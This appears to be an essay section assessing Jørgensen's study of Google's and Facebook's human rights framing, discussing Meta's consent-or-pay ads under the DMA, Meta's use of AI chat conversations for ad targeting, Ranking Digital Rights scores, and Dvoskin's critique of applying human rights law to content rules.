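Mackenzie-Gray Scott worries that privacy will become a privilege for people who can pay. He imagines a struggling woodworker who depends on one platform for his customers and can't afford the fee. The data he gives up instead could bring him advertisements from a predatory lender. This example is a particular problem for the free-service defence, because Zuckerberg and Page justified the model by what it did for people without much money, and under consent or pay those people are the least able to refuse tracking. Mackenzie-Gray Scott also points out that some users can quit, but this doesn't help the woodworker, who needs the platform to reach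 his customers.

Meta added a free option with "less personalised ads" in November 2024, but users reached it only after choosing ads over a subscription. In April 2025 the European Commission found that the 2023 version had breached the DMA and fined Meta €200 million, as Euronews (2026) reported. The fine was about 0.13% of Meta's 2024 revenue. It seems unlikely to change the incentive to collect data, although the Commission can fine up to 10% of turnover and threatened periodic penalties if Meta did not comply.

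Meta then agreed to give users a new choice in January 2026 between sharing all their data for fully personalised advertising and sharing less for less personalised advertising. The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) calls this the first such choice on Meta's social networks, so officials presumably did not consider the 2024 version an effective choice. The Commission planned to gather evidence on how many people used the new option and what effect it had.

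BEUC tested the new screens that month and found some improvement. Meta had removed a message telling users they were "all set" before they reached the choice about personalisation. But users still had to choose between paying and seeing advertisements first, and personalised advertising was probably still selected by default. People who chose less personalisation also got advertising breaks that interrupted their browsing.

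BEUC argues that having less data does not require such breaks, which is persuasive on technical grounds. Meta may want them to make up for lost revenue, which would again raise the question of how much revenue a free service needs. Advertisers have an interest too. *How will the EU DMA “pay or consent” decision impact Meta’s business?*, a critique of the Commission's decision, predicts that many small European businesses would fail without advertising channels like Facebook and Instagram. If that is right, strict rules would do real harm, but the shop in Aarhus could still advertise under a less personalised option.

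The Data Protection Board has suggested that personalised advertising based on preferences users actively state is easier to reconcile with data minimisation than extensive tracking. The woman who visited the clinic could tell Facebook that she likes running and see advertisements for shoes, without Facebook tracking her. That would give her control over what the company learns, which is more than the settings in Jørgensen's study offered.

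Meta has challenged the €200 million fine in court, arguing that the Commission wrongly assessed the "without ads" option, according to MLex's *Meta contests EU fine for breaching DMA at court*. Meta also challenged the Board's opinion, lost in the EU's General Court and appealed in July 2025, according to MLex's *Meta’s appeal over ‘consent or pay’ rejection published by top EU Court* (2025). Germany's highest civil court has asked the Court of Justice whether calling a service free while exploiting consumers' data misleads them, which bears directly on the companies' first defence.

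In a separate competition case, Meta lost an appeal to stop millions of Facebook users from seeking damages for the use of their data, according to Law360's *Meta Fails To Cut Novel Damages From Facebook Data Claim*. Such damages put a price on personal data. Jørgensen notes the tension between privacy as a human right and privacy as property that people can trade away. A payment might compensate users fairly without reducing the data Meta collects.

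Jørgensen and Desai's conclusion therefore no longer describes European law, which now addresses both how much data a platform may use and what happens to people who refuse. Their point about the incentive still holds, because Meta has reason to want users to choose full personalisation and designs the screens on which they choose.

### Advertising based on AI conversations

Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would also use people's conversations with its AI features to personalise content and advertisements. Someone who chats about hiking might see advertisements for hiking boots. Under the heading "You're in Control", the company pointed to its advertising preferences and said it would not use conversations about health, religion, politics and certain other sensitive topics to show advertisements.

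People who use Meta's AI assistant cannot opt out of having their chats used for ads, according to Storyboard18's *Meta to use AI chats to power ads, starting December 16* and TechRadar's *Your chats with Meta AI will start affecting what ads you see*. Storyboard18 adds that the launch excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea, which have stricter privacy rules. Elsewhere, users can adjust the ads that result from a conversation, but they can keep the conversation out of the system only by not using the assistant. Jørgensen described a similar situation in 2016.

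Google gives users a choice at an earlier point in at least one product. Its *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* says that Google does not use personal data in Google Photos for advertisements unless the user shares that data with a service that supports advertisements. If a user connects her photos to Personal Intelligence, a feature of Google Search, Search may use some of that data to personalise advertisements. Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) says that the company is also testing new advertising formats in AI Mode, Search's conversational mode.

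## How far the evidence supports the claim

Jørgensen's argument has three premises:

1. Google and Facebook should assess everything in their business that may affect human rights, because both have committed themselves to the UN Guiding Principles.
2. Removing posts and collecting personal data affect users' freedom of expression and privacy.
3. When the companies' staff talk about human rights, they leave these two activities out.

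Jørgensen concludes that the companies' practice falls short of their commitment. She writes that they apply the Guiding Principles only where a government interferes.

Jørgensen draws a conclusion about the companies' conduct from interviews that show how their staff talk about human rights. She has to assume that if staff don't describe the content rules as a human rights issue, the company doesn't assess them as one either. This is plausible, since people seldom investigate a problem they don't recognise. But a team in Dublin could study whose pictures the nudity rule removes without ever using the words "human rights". The conclusion therefore also needs evidence of what the companies did.

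### What 21 interviews can show

Jørgensen's sample of 21 people is small for two companies that together had more than 70,000 employees at the end of 2015. Still, it is informative that none of them named their own company's practices as a threat to users' rights. If a quarter of all staff had held that view and she had picked her interviewees at random, the chance of interviewing nobody who held it would have been about 0.2%. If one in ten had held it, the chance would have been 11%, or 43% for the eight Facebook interviews alone. So the view was probably not common, but a fair-sized minority could have held it without being represented in her sample.

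Jørgensen found her interviewees through personal contacts, and most worked on policy. Policy employees deal with governments as part of their job, so it isn't surprising that they thought of governments when she asked about threats. Engineers or moderators might have answered differently. But she also interviewed the people responsible for human rights at each company, and if they didn't count the nudity rule as part of their work, probably no one else there did. The sample is therefore better evidence about the companies' human rights work than about the opinions of their staff.

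The ban on recording matters less than it might seem, because the main pattern also appears in the public talks.

Jørgensen herself raises a more serious problem. She found it difficult to get staff to go beyond what was already public, and she says the interviews added little to the official policies. They did show how closely policies, public statements and interviews agreed. She takes this agreement as a sign of a shared frame, but it could equally mean that careful employees were repeating their company's position to a researcher who had come with criticisms. European privacy cases were under way, so employees had good reason to be cautious whatever they thought.

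Jørgensen has good evidence of what staff at Google and Facebook told her, but weaker evidence of what they believed. A Facebook employee who privately thought the nudity rule was indefensible might still have called it a product decision in an interview. The interviews contain little about what the companies did, because staff described internal processes, such as how a difficult removal moves up the hierarchy, only in very general terms.

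Interviewees at both companies described a blunt culture in which staff could argue with top management, mostly about technical solutions. Jørgensen couldn't observe those arguments.

### Evidence of internal debate

Some of Facebook's later arguments became public in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed thousands of internal documents. That September, the Wall Street Journal reported on a 2019 internal review, which found that Facebook had exempted many prominent users from its normal enforcement. The reviewers called this favouritism "not publicly defensible". In *Against Social Media Moralism*, an essay on the public reaction to the leak, Griffin (2021) writes that journalists also found evidence in the documents that Facebook had knowingly encouraged violence and other harms.

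So at least some employees saw the company's own conduct as the problem and said so internally. This complicates any claim that staff could see only governments as the problem. It doesn't refute Jørgensen, because the review came three or four years after her interviews, and employees could object to unequal enforcement without thinking of it as a human rights issue. But it makes the frame look less important as an explanation. If Facebook knew about a harm and carried on, its incentives would more likely explain why, and a better understanding of human rights might not have changed much.

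Similar interview studies suggest that what researchers hear about privacy depends on whom they interview. For *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers and found them pushing their companies to take privacy seriously. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Ari Waldman studied engineers and other technologists and found that they understood privacy narrowly and barely considered it in their designs. Waldman's finding supports Jørgensen's on privacy, and suggests that interviewing more engineers might not have turned up the critics missing from her sample.

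The companies' documents provide similar evidence. In *Governing principles*, Scharlach, Hallinan and Shifman (2024) compared the values in the privacy policies, terms of service and community guidelines of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Twitter and TikTok. They found five principles on all the platforms: expression, community, safety, choice and improvement. They also found that the platforms often made users responsible for acting on these values. "Choice" is close to what Jørgensen's interviewees meant by privacy, and users who have to find the right setting do much of the work of protecting their own privacy.

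This is useful support because it comes from different material and a later period. Since the same ideas appear in the official texts, it's also more likely that the interviewees were giving her the official position. A list of values doesn't show what a platform does when expression and safety conflict.

### What the companies disclosed about their practice

Jørgensen relies mainly on Ranking Digital Rights for evidence of practice. It scores companies on the policies and practices they disclose. She has served on its advisory board, so it is not an entirely independent check. *Negotiating boundaries* reports that the first index, in November 2015, gave Google 65% and Facebook 41%. *Internet Companies Have More Work to Do on Privacy, Freedom of Expression* (Gross, 2018) reports that Google scored 63 in 2018, the highest of 22 companies.

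The specific findings in Ranking Digital Rights' 2017 and 2018 indexes matter more than the total scores. The researchers found evidence that Facebook's senior leadership oversaw issues of expression and privacy, an improvement on 2015. Facebook also disclosed more about its human rights due diligence and had strengthened its commitment to regular impact assessments. Google scored higher overall, but the researchers found no evidence of executive oversight there. Google had committed to assessing human rights risks when it entered new markets, but they found no sign that it assessed how it enforced its own terms. Neither company offered much recourse to users who thought it had violated their rights.

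Jørgensen reports all this fairly, but her conclusion treats the two companies alike. The evidence of a gap was stronger for Google's content rules than for Facebook's due diligence, which was at least improving.

The latest assessment of the two companies is from 2025, since the index that Ranking Digital Rights (2026) published the following year covers only telecommunications companies. No platform scored above 50%, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2025). The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index* lists these scores for Google's parent company, Alphabet, and for Meta:

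| | Total | Governance | Freedom of expression | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 49 | 58 | 44 | 49 |
| Meta | 47 | 64 | 38 | 46 |

The fall in Google's score from 65% in 2015 doesn't mean its conduct got worse, because Ranking Digital Rights added standards on algorithms and targeted advertising in 2020. The differences between the columns are more interesting, because both companies did best on governance, which includes commitments and oversight, and worst on freedom of expression. Meta scored 26 points higher on governance than on freedom of expression.

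The findings on impact assessments come closest to Jørgensen's claim. In *Digital platforms*, its scorecard for Alphabet, Ranking Digital Rights found relatively strong disclosure about risks from government regulation but little evidence of due diligence on policy enforcement, algorithms or targeted advertising. Alphabet was still the only company to disclose any assessment of its targeted advertising, which came from a civil rights audit. Ranking Digital Rights could not tell whether the audit was part of a regular process. Meta had become less open about whether it assessed its targeted advertising.

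Meta did improve in other ways. It explained more about how its algorithms rank and recommend content, and it made end-to-end encryption the default on Messenger. But it still reported much of its enforcement under the single heading "content actioned", so readers couldn't tell how often it had deleted posts rather than only adding fact-checking labels.

The companies describe themselves more favourably. Meta's corporate human rights policy, adopted in 2021, commits it to respecting human rights as set out in the Guiding Principles. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US corporate human rights index Alphabet July 2025* (2025) reproduces Alphabet's statement that it builds human rights principles into its "day-to-day decision-making". Alphabet also says that its Human Rights Program manages due diligence, including impact assessments.

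*Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (Anjum, 2026) gives some outside support for these statements. When the GNI assessed both companies in 2025, Google had made its Human Rights Executive Council part of a wider compliance council and enlarged its human rights team. At Meta, two senior executives shared oversight and could take issues to the chief executive, and the human rights team had set formal thresholds for starting an assessment. This is much more than Ranking Digital Rights could find at Google in 2018. However, both companies belong to the GNI, and its principles are mainly about government demands.

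Meta's overhaul of its content policies in January 2025 was an obvious test of such a system, and the Oversight Board complained that Meta had published no due diligence on it. Meta may have done an assessment and kept it private, but that would still fall short of the Guiding Principles, which expect companies to account publicly for how they deal with their effects on people.

Ranking Digital Rights sometimes goes further and says that companies are "failing to conduct" regular assessments, which an index of disclosures can't establish. The index can show that after ten years of scrutiny Google and Meta still published more about how they handled governments than about how they assessed their own rules and advertising. So there is good evidence of a gap between the companies' commitment and what they can show they have done, which is a narrower claim than Jørgensen's. The gap should shrink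 in the EU as the Digital Services Act makes yearly risk assessments compulsory. Anjum reports that Google has built the Act's requirements into its existing risk management.

### Whether content rules have to follow human rights law

Everything so far depends on the Guiding Principles applying to content rules as Jørgensen thinks they do. In *Expert Governance of Online Speech*, Dvoskin (2023) disputes the reading, now common among scholars and campaigners, that under the Principles social media companies should align their content rules with international human rights law.

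Her argument is partly historical. In 2003 a UN expert body approved draft norms that would have given companies the same general obligations as states, within their own areas of activity. Business and many governments objected, and the UN's human rights commission refused to endorse the draft. John Ruggie, who then wrote the Guiding Principles, thought the draft had confused states' obligations with companies'. Under his principles, companies should avoid harming the rights listed in the treaties, but they don't take on the obligations that the treaties set for governments.

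In the 1990s Nike said it was not responsible for conditions in factories it didn't own, even after Life magazine published a photograph of a twelve-year-old boy stitching footballs. Under the Guiding Principles, Nike should have found out whether its suppliers used child labour and dealt with it if they did. The right at stake in that case is easy to identify. Dvoskin argues that this is much harder for a deleted Facebook post, because international law recognises no right to speak on privately owned media free of the owner's editorial policies. If it did, she points out, the New York Times would have to apply the Covenant's test when deciding what to print.

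This is a strong objection to part of Jørgensen's case. *Negotiating boundaries* places the companies under a "normative obligation" to meet human rights standards, then describes those standards as minimum guarantees for any state intervention. It also criticises the companies for rules that allow less expression than the law does. If Dvoskin is right, such rules don't in themselves breach the Guiding Principles, and Facebook may ban nudity that a government would have to allow.

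Dvoskin's objection is much weaker against the claim that the companies should assess the effects of their rules. She agrees that companies should assess how their products affect people's rights in each market and act against any violations they contribute to. Her example is Myanmar, where UN investigators found that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred and that the company could not provide figures for hate speech in the country. But the harm there came from posts that stayed up, and Jørgensen worries more about lawful posts that the companies take down. Dvoskin's objection is harder to answer for those posts, because if nobody has a right to post on Facebook, it is unclear what the companies would assess.

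One answer is that a removal can affect a person's freedom of expression without violating a duty to publish. The investigators found that for most users in Myanmar, Facebook was the internet. Someone who lost an account there lost most of their means of reaching the public, whereas a writer rejected by the New York Times can try another newspaper. A company can also enforce a rule more harshly against one ethnic group than another, which raises a discrimination problem whatever the rule is. These seem good enough reasons to investigate, though they don't determine what the rule should be.

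The objection hardly affects the argument about privacy. When Facebook stores the location of a woman visiting a clinic, it handles her data itself, and European law already gives it duties towards her. Jørgensen's criticism of data collection therefore holds almost entirely. The one difficulty is that data minimisation comes from European law, not from the Covenant.

Dvoskin's work also raises a doubt about what would happen if staff started describing content rules as a human rights issue. The Oversight Board has described them that way since its first decisions in 2021. That April it considered a video of two people in blackface as Black Pete, a figure in Dutch folklore. The Board said human rights law would not let a state ban blackface in general, but it upheld Facebook's general ban and found the company had met its human rights responsibilities. *Neutral Governance*, Dvoskin Dannecker's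 earlier draft of the article, notes that in every decision up to then the Board had found a legitimate aim behind Facebook's rules, including its broad nudity ban.

The Board may have been right about blackface, but a company can evidently adopt the language of human rights and keep the same rule. Doing so mostly adds a duty to give reasons, which is worth having but is less than Jørgensen seems to promise.

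### Whether rights language hides corporate power

Other critics think the approach is too narrow. Griffin, drawing on the Yale law professor Amy Kapczynski, argues that human rights frameworks focus on wrongdoing in particular decisions affecting individuals, which obscures the economic structures behind those decisions. When people demand that Facebook and Google respect users' rights, they can lose sight of how the companies got their power and whether they should exist in their present form. If a painter wins an appeal and Facebook restores her picture, for example, the company still writes the rules and makes money in the same way.

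Karppinen and Puukko (2020), in *Four Discourses of Digital Rights*, add that the meaning of a right depends on who defines it. Activists, governments and companies can all use the same language for different purposes. Jørgensen's interviews are a good example, because a company that calls itself a defender of free speech against governments is also arguing that governments should leave it alone.

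Jørgensen is less open to this criticism than many writers on rights. In *Rights Talk* she discusses the advertising business model and asks whether the platforms have become infrastructure. In an interview about the 2019 book, she told the Association for Progressive Communications (APC) that the technology does not make today's "surveillance economy" inevitable. She said society could choose another way and pointed to growing interest in data justice and data ownership.

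Her institute's later advice is more specific. In *Tech Giants and Human Rights*, Methven O'Brien, Jørgensen and Hogan (2021) use expectations developed by the ethics council of the Swedish national pension funds to set out what investors should expect of these companies. They say human rights risks often come from business models, incentives and dominant market positions as well as individual products. Companies should therefore assess the risks of both their business models and their activities. They should also consider whether pay and incentives take enough account of human rights, and give people who suffer harm a way to complain.

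This answers Griffin on the diagnosis but only partly on the remedy. Even if Meta assessed its business model and found that advertising gave it a reason to collect too much data, it would still decide what to do about the problem. Investors could press the board, but Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the voting shares. Most of the document's recommendations leave the companies' market power unchanged, though it would be unfair to expect advice for investors to include a plan for breaking up the companies.

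Amnesty International's *Breaking up with Big Tech* (2025) makes a human rights argument for tackling the market power of Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple. So Griffin is wrong if she means that a rights argument can't address economic structure, though she may be right that it usually doesn't. The most direct legal challenges to Google's power have come from competition law, which doesn't require a judge to find that Google violated anyone's human rights. As Ranking Digital Rights recounts, one American judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly over internet search, and another ruled in April 2025 that it had illegally monopolized advertising technology.
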